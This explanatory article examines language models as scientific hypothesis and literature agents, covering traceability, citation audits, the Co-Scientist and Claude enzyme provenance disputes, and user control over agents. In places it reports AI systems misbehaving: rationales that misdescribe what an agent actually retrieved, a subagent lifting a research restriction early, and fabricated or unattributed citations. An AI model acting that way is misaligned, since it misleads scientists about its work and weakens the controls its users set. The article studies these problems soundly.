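# Language models as scientific retrieval and reasoning agents: control, traceability and unverifiable rationales

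## What does a scientist get when a language model proposes a hypothesis?

Scientists use language models to search the published literature and to propose hypotheses, which are tentative explanations or predictions that an experiment could refute. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece according to its estimated probability given everything before it. Developers train the network on a very large body of writing, including scientific articles, by adjusting its many internal values, called weights, until it continues text well. They usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The finished model can discuss almost any disease fluently. How much a scientist can find out about where its suggestions came from depends largely on the software and data around the model. The easiest way to see this is to compare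 what happens when the same request is made with different software and data.

### One request, answered in different ways

Say a physician wants a new treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold.

The physician can simply type the question into a model that has no search engine, database or other tool. This is called direct prompting, or closed-book use. The model might answer "fish oil, because omega-3 fatty acids make the blood less viscous". Both the suggestion and the reason come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights, with no record of which document it came from. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* that direct prompting is simple, but that the quality of the output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt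 and on what the model already knows about the subject. *HypER* (2025), which describes a system for building hypotheses from chains of published findings, calls the output of an unassisted model "ungrounded".

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first fetches passages about Raynaud's from a collection of articles and adds them to the model's prompt. The reply can then include references that the physician can open and read. However, the model can still answer from parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, without using the retrieved passages.

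An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and receiving the results. Given the same request, an agent might search for Raynaud's, find reports of thick blood, search again for substances that thin it, look up their side effects in a drug database, and then propose fish oil. The program around the model is called the scaffold. As Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the scaffold formats the prompts, routes the tool calls, adds each result to the conversation history and repeats until a stopping condition is met. A scaffold is ordinary code, so a person can read it, change it and make it keep a log, which nobody can do with the model's weights.

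Scientists have already tested some agents' proposals in the laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and experts chose the most promising. *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that three of the five drugs the team tested were active against the disease in the laboratory. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines literature-search agents with a data-analysis agent. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* reports that the system identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a candidate for treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. As Nature Asia noted, such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and both teams want a scientist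 to remain involved.

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed entities joined by typed relations. One entry might be "eicosapentaenoic acid lowers blood viscosity", and another "Raynaud's syndrome involves raised blood viscosity". Eicosapentaenoic acid is an omega-3 fatty acid found in fish oil. A program can find the path from the acid to the disease and give it to the language model, or an agent can query the graph as one of several tools. A physician can then examine the path one relation at a time, as long as each relation is still linked to the article it came from.

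### DENDRAL

Computers were helping to form scientific hypotheses decades before language models, and at least one early program, DENDRAL, left very little of its working hidden. DENDRAL was a Stanford project in organic chemistry, and William White wrote the first prototype of its central component in 1965. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes DENDRAL's problem as finding the molecular structure that most plausibly explains a mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons to break its molecules, then sorts the charged fragments by mass. The chemist has to infer the molecule from the resulting row of peaks.

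*DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), written by four of the project's members, describes a cycle of planning, generating and testing. In planning, the program applied rules from expert chemists, each of the form "this set of peaks implies that the molecule contains this substructure". It used the conclusions to list substructures to include and substructures to avoid. The generator then produced every arrangement of the atoms that satisfied these lists, each exactly once. The team proved mathematically that the underlying algorithm was complete and produced no duplicates. In testing, another set of rules predicted how each candidate would break up in the spectrometer. The program compared each predicted spectrum with the measured one and ranked the candidates by how well they matched. The prediction rules also had labels, which the output used to show the source of each predicted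 peak.

In a recorded session with CONGEN, the interactive form of the generator, a chemist has a compound with the formula C12H14O and enters ten items of information about it, including an oxygen-bearing keto group in a five-membered ring, two carbon–carbon double bonds of a certain type, and no methyl groups. One item is explicitly an assumption, that the molecule has no rings of three or four atoms. CONGEN first treats the known fragments as single units and finds 18 arrangements. Expanding the ring fragment into its atoms raises the count to 29, and expanding the double bonds gives the final output of 47 structures. The program discards candidates for the reasons stated in the constraints "and only for those reasons", so a chemist can check the constraints to see why a structure is missing. A chemist who doubts the assumption about small rings can remove it and run the program again.

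DENDRAL achieved this clarity on one narrow problem with a well-defined measure of success. Its hypotheses all had to be graphs of atoms and bonds, and molecules of more than about 100 atoms were out of practical reach. Its rules also rested on chemists' judgement, and Lindsay and colleagues concede that the planning programs had little explicit formal theory behind them. A user could always see which rule had eliminated a candidate, but that did not show whether the rule was a good one. Even so, Ríos-García and colleagues seem right to contrast DENDRAL, whose every inference was open to inspection, with language-model agents, whose behaviour derives from statistical regularities that their developers never wrote down and that outsiders largely cannot examine.

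### Swanson, fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The invented answer about fish oil has a real history. In 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome after noticing a connection between two bodies of medical writing. He did not run an experiment or use a language model.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the general method. Suppose one literature establishes that a factor A changes a bodily condition B, and a separate literature establishes that B affects a disease C. Anyone who read both could conclude that A might affect C. If the two literatures never cite each other, and no later article cites them together, then quite possibly nobody has read them together, and the link between A and C can go unnoticed even though both findings are published. For the fish-oil case, *Two medical literatures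 that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles from one literature with 34 from the other.

| Link | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Dietary fish oil changes the blood, for example by lowering its viscosity | The 25 articles on fish oil and blood that Swanson examined |
| B–C | Patients with Raynaud's can have abnormally viscous blood, and changes like those above might help them | The 34 articles on blood changes and Raynaud's |
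| A–C | Fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's | Swanson's own inference |

Research on the A–B side had its own purposes, such as understanding cardiovascular disease. In one such study, *Platelet-membrane fatty acids, platelet aggregation, and thromboxane formation during a mackerel diet* (1980), seven healthy men ate a mackerel diet for a week, and their platelets, the cells that start clotting, clumped together less readily.

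The conclusion can be wrong even if both links are right. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing any of its symptoms. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore say the purpose is to draw attention to an association that may deserve investigation, not to "prove" the A–C link. They count this one as a successful prediction, citing a first clinical trial two years after Swanson's analysis. A trial of about that date, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time in the cold before an attack began had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared in primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not in the secondary form, which accompanies another illness, so the trial supported a narrower claim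 than the original one. According to the abstract, fish oil was chosen because omega-3 fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. The abstract does not mention Swanson, so it is unclear whether his hypothesis influenced the decision to run the trial.

Accounts differ on how Swanson came to the idea. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on an interactive discovery tool, a search on Raynaud's turned up a few reports of viscous blood and stiff red cells, and a search of the literature on those blood factors then led to fish oil. That would be close to open discovery, which begins at one end and looks for the other. Closed discovery begins with both ends and looks for the terms between them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states that Swanson did not use the open model here. The same paper ranked everything indirectly connected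 to Raynaud's by the number of shared relationships, and fish oil came 1,025th. A different ranking method might well do better, but the literature evidently held many A–B–C paths, and it took Swanson's judgement to pick this one.

### Control, and three kinds of traceability

Controllability is how far a user can set in advance, or change midway, what a system searches, which steps it may take and what it may conclude. DENDRAL's users had considerable control because they could revise the constraints at any stage. So did users of ARROWSMITH, the software that Swanson and Smalheiser built for their method. The user chose a disease and a candidate treatment, and the program listed the words that appeared both in titles of articles on the disease and in titles of articles on the treatment, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative words. The user then decided which of the listed words to follow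 up. A physician who prompts a model directly can type "consider only approved drugs", but nothing outside the model enforces the instruction.

Traceability is how far a reader can follow a claim back to its sources and to the steps that led from them to the claim. It covers three things that are easy to confuse. Origin is where the idea came from. Support is what backs it up, regardless of who thought of it or how. Process is what the system or person actually did along the way, including the searches, the calculations and the candidates they dropped. A claim's provenance is a record of its sources, the operations applied to them, and who or what applied them.

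The fish-oil hypothesis has excellent support, because anyone can collect the articles behind each link and argue with them, but its origin is disputed. For a structure on CONGEN's list, the process is almost completely open, while the support is only as good as the chemist's constraints. A physician who prompts a model directly starts with neither origin nor process, but can often find support afterwards by searching for articles on omega-3 fatty acids and viscosity. This search is worth doing, though the articles show only that the idea is reasonable, not where the model got it. An agent's log shows more of the process, since it can list every query and every document returned, but it doesn't include what happened inside the model between receiving a document and writing the next line.

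### Rationales that nobody can check

A language model usually gives a rationale, its stated reasons for the answer, along with a hypothesis. Sometimes it also writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem before replying. A rationale is unverifiable when the reader cannot tell whether it describes what produced the answer.

The invented reply about fish oil is a good example because its pharmacology is sound. Swanson's case is a landmark, so the training text of any large model very probably contains many retellings of it. The model may therefore have produced "fish oil" because those words often appear near "Raynaud's", and supplied viscosity as a fitting reason. It may instead have reached the answer through viscosity, but the physician would see the same sentence in either case.

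An unverifiable rationale differs from a false one. If an agent cites an article's results as the basis for its rationale, but the log shows that it retrieved only the title, the reader can prove that the rationale misdescribes what happened. A rationale can also be wrong about the world, for instance that fish oil thickens the blood, and the reader can find the error by checking the literature.

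Whether a hypothesis has been tested is a separate question from whether its rationale can be verified. In 1986 the hypothesis that fish oil could treat Raynaud's was untested, but any reader with a library could check each step of the argument for it. The leukaemia drugs that Co-Scientist proposed have been tested in the laboratory, but their effect on leukaemia cells cannot show whether the model's written reasons were the ones that led it to propose them.

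A stated rationale or citation is usually called faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Researchers study faithfulness by experimenting on models, because rereading the text will not reveal it. Discussions sometimes conflate faithfulness with justification. In *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*, Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) complain that hypothesis generators often work as opaque "black boxes", and recommend retrieval and causal models partly because these would help a language model justify its hypotheses. These methods may well help, but a better justification does not show that the model relied on it.

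### Three questions about a cited source

When a model cites a source, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model's answer depended on it.

Suppose the model proposes fish oil for Raynaud's and cites the mackerel study. A library search will confirm that the study exists. The experiment measured platelets in seven healthy men, so it supports the claim that a diet of oily fish can make platelets less prone to clump, but not the claim that fish oil relieves Raynaud's. Researchers call this kind of support, in which the claim follows from the passage, entailment. Even when the cited passage entails the claim, the model might have proposed fish oil if it had never received the study. To test whether the answer depends on the study, someone has to remove the study, or reverse its result, and see whether the answer changes.

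*Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Google's Gemini model proposes biological explanations for changes in the appearance of cells under the microscope. Each hypothesis must cite at least one observation and at least one retrieved item, using identifiers that match the material in the prompt. A program checks the identifiers, and if the check fails, the model tries again, up to three times. This check catches invented references, but a reference can pass even if it is irrelevant or if the model would have written the same hypothesis without it.

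## Why can a directly prompted model not say where its hypothesis came from?

The program in the cell-microscopy pipeline could check each identifier because the prompt contained the items the model had to cite. A physician who types a question about Raynaud's syndrome into a model without tools gives it no items to cite. If the physician asks for a source, the model can usually produce a reference with authors, a title, a journal and a year, but it composes this reference from its weights, as it did the hypothesis.

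### How training loses the source

During training, a program compares the network's probabilities for the next piece of text with the piece that actually follows and computes a loss, which is large if the network gave the correct piece a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version of the procedure, the finished weights are

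$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{k} \nabla L_k(\theta_{k-1})$$

where θ₀ stands for the random starting weights, η for the step size, and Lₖ for the loss on the k-th batch of text. Real training programs adjust the step sizes as they go, but they build up the weights in the same way.

Training adds every document's contribution to the same set of weights. An article on fish oil changes an enormous number of weights by tiny amounts, and the next batch, which might contain recipes and football reports, changes the same weights again. The training program keeps only the accumulated result, and nobody can recover the separate contributions from that alone, just as nobody can work out who bought what from a shop's total takings for the year. The contributions also depend on one another, because the program calculates each gradient using the weights that earlier documents produced.

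Models can still learn references, because reference lists are part of the training text. Swanson's 1986 article on fish oil is cited in nearly the same form in a great many lists, so a large model can probably reproduce its details correctly. When a study has been cited only twice, the model still assigns probabilities to surnames, title words and journals, and it produces a reference that looks typical of the field but may be wrong. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such errors partly to the training objective, which favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text. It adds that later training on human ratings can make the errors worse, since it may penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident reply.

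Even a correct reference doesn't reveal where the hypothesis came from. It shows that the model has learned to associate a topic with an article. The model could have learned about fish oil and Raynaud's from a textbook, a lecture transcript and fifty blog posts, and still give Swanson's article as the source because that is what people usually cite.

### What training-data attribution can recover

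Training-data attribution is the attempt to work out afterwards which training documents were responsible for an output. In principle, researchers could test a document's influence by retraining the model without it and checking whether the output becomes less probable. Retraining a large model for every candidate document would take far too much computation, so they use approximations.

One approximation, the influence function, compares two gradients. The first shows which changes to the weights would make the answer more probable, and the second shows how training on the document would change the weights. The function combines them into a score, correcting for how the weights jointly affect the loss. A high score means that training on the document probably pushed the model towards the answer.

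If the training text contains 200 retellings of the fish-oil story, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each could receive a score near zero, even though removing all 200 might well change the answer. A document can also score high because the model learned something about the answer's vocabulary or style from it, even if the document never mentioned the idea.

A simpler method searches the training text for long runs of words that also appear in the output. This works well for copied wording but poorly for paraphrase, and a hypothesis can be worded in many ways. A match also shows only that the passage was in the training text, not that it produced the output.

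A researcher with access to the training text can find copied passages, and one who also has the weights can list documents that may have contributed to the hypothesis. This evidence is useful but falls well short of a citation. A physician using the model usually has neither the text nor the weights, because the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish them.

### Invented references

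A fabricated or hallucinated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Early experiments measured how often models produced them by asking for references and looking each one up. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* cites a count in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, were entirely fabricated, against 18% for its successor, GPT-4. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes an estimate of 30–69% for biomedical questions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 19.9% to 91.4% across experiments from 2023 to 2025. The rates vary widely because the experiments used different models, subjects and prompts. The models behind the older figures are now obsolete.

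*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a larger test from March 2026, covers ten commercial models, four academic fields and 69,557 citations. When the prompt did not ask for references, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and the study concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication. This fairly describes when fake references appear. But a model that is not asked for references has no better record of where its claims came from, and the request only makes that gap visible.

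In the same study, keeping only the citations on which at least three models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Agreement presumably helps because a real reference looks much the same wherever it occurs in the training text, whereas models that invent references tend to invent different ones. This filter probably favours famous articles, though, and it can only establish that a work exists.

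A program with a search tool can copy a paper's title and authors from a database record, but the model may still write a reference from memory.

### Two audits of published papers

In May 2026, two groups published studies that looked for fabricated references in the scientific literature. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, and a 10% sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

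The program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from the bibliographic databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model removed entries that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The program then looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some real references also fail such a search, for example because the title is garbled or the journal is obscure, and this happened before language models came into use. The researchers therefore used the unmatched rate from those earlier years as a baseline and counted only the excess over it as hallucinated.

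| Collection | Papers examined | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in August 2025, so Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in these collections for 2025. This method estimates a total, so it can't show that any particular reference is fake.

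The other audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, did label individual references. It defined a fabricated reference as one whose claimed title matches no existing publication. The team compared titles with the records for the references' identifiers, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar (Particle News, *Lancet Audit*). They used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). A reference counted as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases (HealthDay, *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*).

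The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates appear to be for fabricated references, not affected papers, since only one in 277 papers (about 36 per 10,000) had at least one fabricated reference in early 2026.

The two audits disagree about the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is about twice the number that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* study, as Practical Neurology notes, excluded references without PubMed identifiers. An invented article has no identifier, so a fake reference would be counted only if it carried one belonging to another article. The *Lancet* team also checked how many of the flagged references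 were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications the method had missed. Its count therefore looks like a minimum. The higher estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary bibliographic errors stayed at their old level, which is plausible but hard to prove. Both audits found a steep rise from about the middle of 2024.

Neither audit measures how often models invent references, because researchers may delete most of the fakes before submitting a paper, and some fakes may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. The evidence that language models caused much of the rise is indirect but fairly good. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated citations in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.441, and they found the same pattern among individual papers.

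The hallucinated references also fit the account of training above. Their author names were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. When the names did match, the researchers had on average 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. A model that assembles a reference from probable parts should tend to use names that occur often.

As fake citations accumulate, looking up a title may become a less reliable way to check that a paper exists. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version. Some fakes now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The audit's last step accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake cited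 that often would have been counted as real.

### Ideas without a reference

A proposal that repeats a published idea without citing it is much harder to detect than an invented reference, which a search can expose in seconds. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language processing to look for such proposals.

The experts examined 50 documents written by language models. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with a pipeline from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which human reviewers had judged AI proposals to be more novel than human ones. Four more were examples that Si's team had published, and the last ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step.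 A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies.

Seven documents kept a score of 5 and five kept a score of 4, together 24% of the total. The figure is 36% if we include cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached. One of Si's published examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match.

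The scores may be inflated because Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by two points or more. The experts did not examine human proposals under the same instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether the models borrow more than doctoral students do. Close similarity also doesn't prove copying, because two people, or a person and a model, can arrive at the same method independently. Still, the earlier authors' confirmations make it hard to dismiss the overlaps as the experts' imagination.

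Software was not much help in finding the earlier papers. The pipeline's built-in check, in which a model searched Semantic Scholar for similar work and compared it with the proposal, discarded only about 1% of proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 known papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the disguised proposals when it was given the original paper, 51.3% when it had to find the original through Semantic Scholar, and 1.3% when it relied on parametric knowledge alone. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected none of the 36 it received. Finding the right paper is evidently the difficult part, and a scientist who receives an unattributed idea has to do the same.

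Unlike a directly prompted model, the pipeline retrieved papers on the topic before the model proposed anything, so a borrowed method could have come from either the prompt or the weights. A saved list of the retrieved papers, with the text the model received, would have made it possible to tell which. If the paper on uncertainty was on the list, its method was in the prompt when the model wrote the proposal. If not, the model either learned the method in training or came up with it independently, and only the training data could help to decide which.

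### The phage hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist, the multi-agent system that proposed the leukaemia drugs, was the subject of a similar argument in early 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that move between bacteria. Some of these build their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The group wanted to know how the same elements had spread to many bacterial species. Its experiments, not yet published, had already shown that the elements can use tails from different phages and that the tail determines which species they can enter. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after about two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

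New Scientist then pointed to a 2023 paper by the same team, which the system had received as input. The paper already described how these elements take phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell. They later discovered that tails from outside the cell also work. Penadés thought that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

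This resembles Swanson's method because the conclusion joins two findings, that the elements take phage tails and that tails help determine which bacteria a phage can infect. Whether this counts as a discovery is partly a matter of taste, but the researchers could tell where the main premise came from because they knew what they had given the system. It is less certain how much the 2023 paper contributed. A complete log of the other articles the system retrieved would reduce that uncertainty, as would a second run without the 2023 paper, ideally using a model that was not trained on it either.

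### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to resolve, because the possible source was unpublished and the training data are private. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool. The new system also has an array of repeats, which lies beside a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and a partner gene whose function is unknown.

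Zhang Mengran's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a search in which about 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidate systems and then concentrated on 20. One agent flagged a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual phage enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the case for human review.

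Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises the press reports, says that the team had used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. In an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he added that extensions had given Claude access to parts of the group's Google Drive and Slack messages. Mestre said that he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his work, although Sabah's headline refers to a "stolen" discovery. He objected mainly to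 the word "autonomous", since the agents had received a narrow biological problem and data already prepared by experts. He said that he would call the result AI-assisted science rather than a fully autonomous discovery, even if Claude had reached it independently of his work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), says the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The report also links this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

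The overlap between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. Mestre told Anadolu that both involved the same genes in the same viruses, but two groups that search the same kind of genetic data and find a real pattern would also end up with the same genes. Bot Mutiny quotes another biologist, Seth Shipman, as saying "Many of us know about these systems." That makes independent discovery more plausible and the finding less new.

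The transcripts are better evidence. If complete, they show which files and articles the agents opened, and so whether any of Mestre's material reached them during the search, but they can't exclude an influence from training. A model that had already learned about the jumbotrons could have opened the DNA sequence, remarked on the repeats and left much the same transcript. The internal signals help to explain why the model reacted to repeated DNA, but not where it learned that such repeats are worth reporting. It could probably have learned this from the public literature on CRISPR alone.

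To answer the training question, it would be useful to have a dated inventory of everything that went into the model, with the origin of each collection and the terms on which Anthropic obtained it. An independent auditor could use it to check the statement about user transcripts and find out whether that statement also covers files that Claude opened through an extension. It would also make sense to search the training text for "jumbotron" or passages from the group's drafts, although this might miss a paraphrase. Anthropic's denial may be entirely accurate, but outsiders have no way to verify it.

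The records relevant to Mestre's objection to the word "autonomous" are the original prompt, the agents' instructions, and dated notes of what the team knew before the search began. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report divides the work into a search "without human intervention" and a later analysis that the scientists directed. The notes would show whether anyone had already suspected that these enzymes were interesting.

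Another possible test is to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first shared its findings. If that model also flagged the repeats, the unpublished work was not necessary for the discovery. A failure would be hard to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude despite the denial. In the Anadolu interview, he asked AI companies for clear rules on how long they keep data, explicit consent instead of vague default settings, and a firm separation between the data a model handles in use and the data used to train it. He also wanted researchers to be able to audit which connected services an agent can reach. His group could then have checked which of its files Claude could open.

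## How much control does the user have over the search and the reasoning?

Mestre wanted to check which of his group's files Claude could open. A scientist may want to settle several other things before an agent starts work. Someone looking for a Raynaud's treatment might want the agent to search only PubMed, ignore everything published after 2020, consider only approved drugs, link drug to disease through at most two intermediate findings, stop after 50 searches, and wait for approval before ranking the candidates. A colleague who repeats the search should also get the same result.

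A user can ask for all of this in a prompt, which often makes the model much more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee that it will. Asking for repeatability is especially unreliable, because a new run normally starts with no record of the previous one. A guarantee has to come from the software or data around the model.

| What the scientist wants to fix | Design that can enforce it | What can still get through |
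|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A search tool that reaches only the chosen collection | Parametric knowledge |
| Date cut-off | A database that withholds later documents | Later findings that the model learned in training |
| Entity and relation types | A graph query, or a program that rejects other types | Entries with the wrong label |
| Length of an inference path | A path search with a maximum number of links | Steps that the model adds when it puts the path into words |
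| Stopping rule | A counter in the scaffold for searches, hours or cost | An early stop, unless the scaffold also sets a minimum |
| Human decisions | A scaffold that halts until a person responds | Approval without real checking |
| Repeatability | Saved documents, prompts, settings and model version | Changes that a provider makes to a hosted model |

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, set a date cut-off by letting their agents retrieve only papers that already existed when the agents' starting papers came out. This kept later papers out of the search results, but the models may have read some of them in training. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, addressed this problem by giving papers from 2026 to models released in 2025.

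A stopping rule also gives the user less control if a model can waive it. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents settled on an approach too early, so the researchers barred them from writing their papers during the first 48 hours. However, a subagent, a second model working for the first, could lift this restriction early by rating the exploration as sufficient. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

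### Wording and repeated runs

*When Stability Fails* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on selecting genes from experimental data. Each model returned the same genes whenever it was given the same prompt. The researchers then compared two similar prompts that differed in emphasis, and measured what share of the shorter gene list also appeared in the longer one. The overlap was 1.00 for Claude, 0.85 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for Gemini. Some of the rewordings in the study contrasted effect size with statistical significance, which are different criteria, so part of the change in a gene list may be legitimate. But a scientist who checked Gemini only by repeating one prompt would have seen perfect agreement and missed how much the wording affected the results.

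Users can't easily guess which edits to a prompt will change the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from noise.

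However, the wording of a prompt does not always make much difference. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse published studies under three prompts: a neutral one, one to presume that the claim was robust, and one to act as a sceptical reviewer. Its estimates came close to the original effect in 24%, 24% and 28% of studies, respectively. This suggests that a leading prompt will not necessarily produce the desired answer, but asking for scepticism also changed little. Wording probably matters less when the data are fixed and the statistics are standard than in an open request for ideas.

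A user can also mistake chance variation for control. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested instructions that gave a model the profile of a profession. In three runs on the same 280 questions, the profile changed the score by 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points. A user who saw only the first run might have concluded that the profile helped.

Open-ended planning varies more visibly. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) had an agent write a research plan 30 times from the same document. The plans overlapped substantially but differed in their physical models and methods of analysis, and the literature the agent retrieved also varied. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compares this kind of variation to that between teams of human analysts, who can also reach different conclusions from the same data. It therefore makes sense to run the agent several times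 rather than rely on one result.

Outsiders often lack what they need to repeat a particular run. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released code, but only 38% had released either execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

### Many ideas, but few different ones

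Generating thousands of ideas and choosing the best may not get around this variation, because most of the ideas can be duplicates. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, generated 4,000 short ideas on each of their topics, and only about 200 of the 4,000 remained after they removed duplicates. They compared ideas by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the numerical representations of two texts point in the same direction, and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier one.

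Newer models still produce a narrow range of ideas, even when the prompt demands originality. Tang and Yang analysed 219,655 ideas from five models, each run in five set-ups, from a single prompt to multi-agent systems. Within a research area, the average distance between two AI ideas was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human research did.

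In one of the set-ups, Agent Laboratory, the prompt included the instruction to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, but they were also the most similar to one another. The instruction evidently didn't produce a wide range of ideas, but it may not have caused these results, because the set-ups differed in more than their wording.

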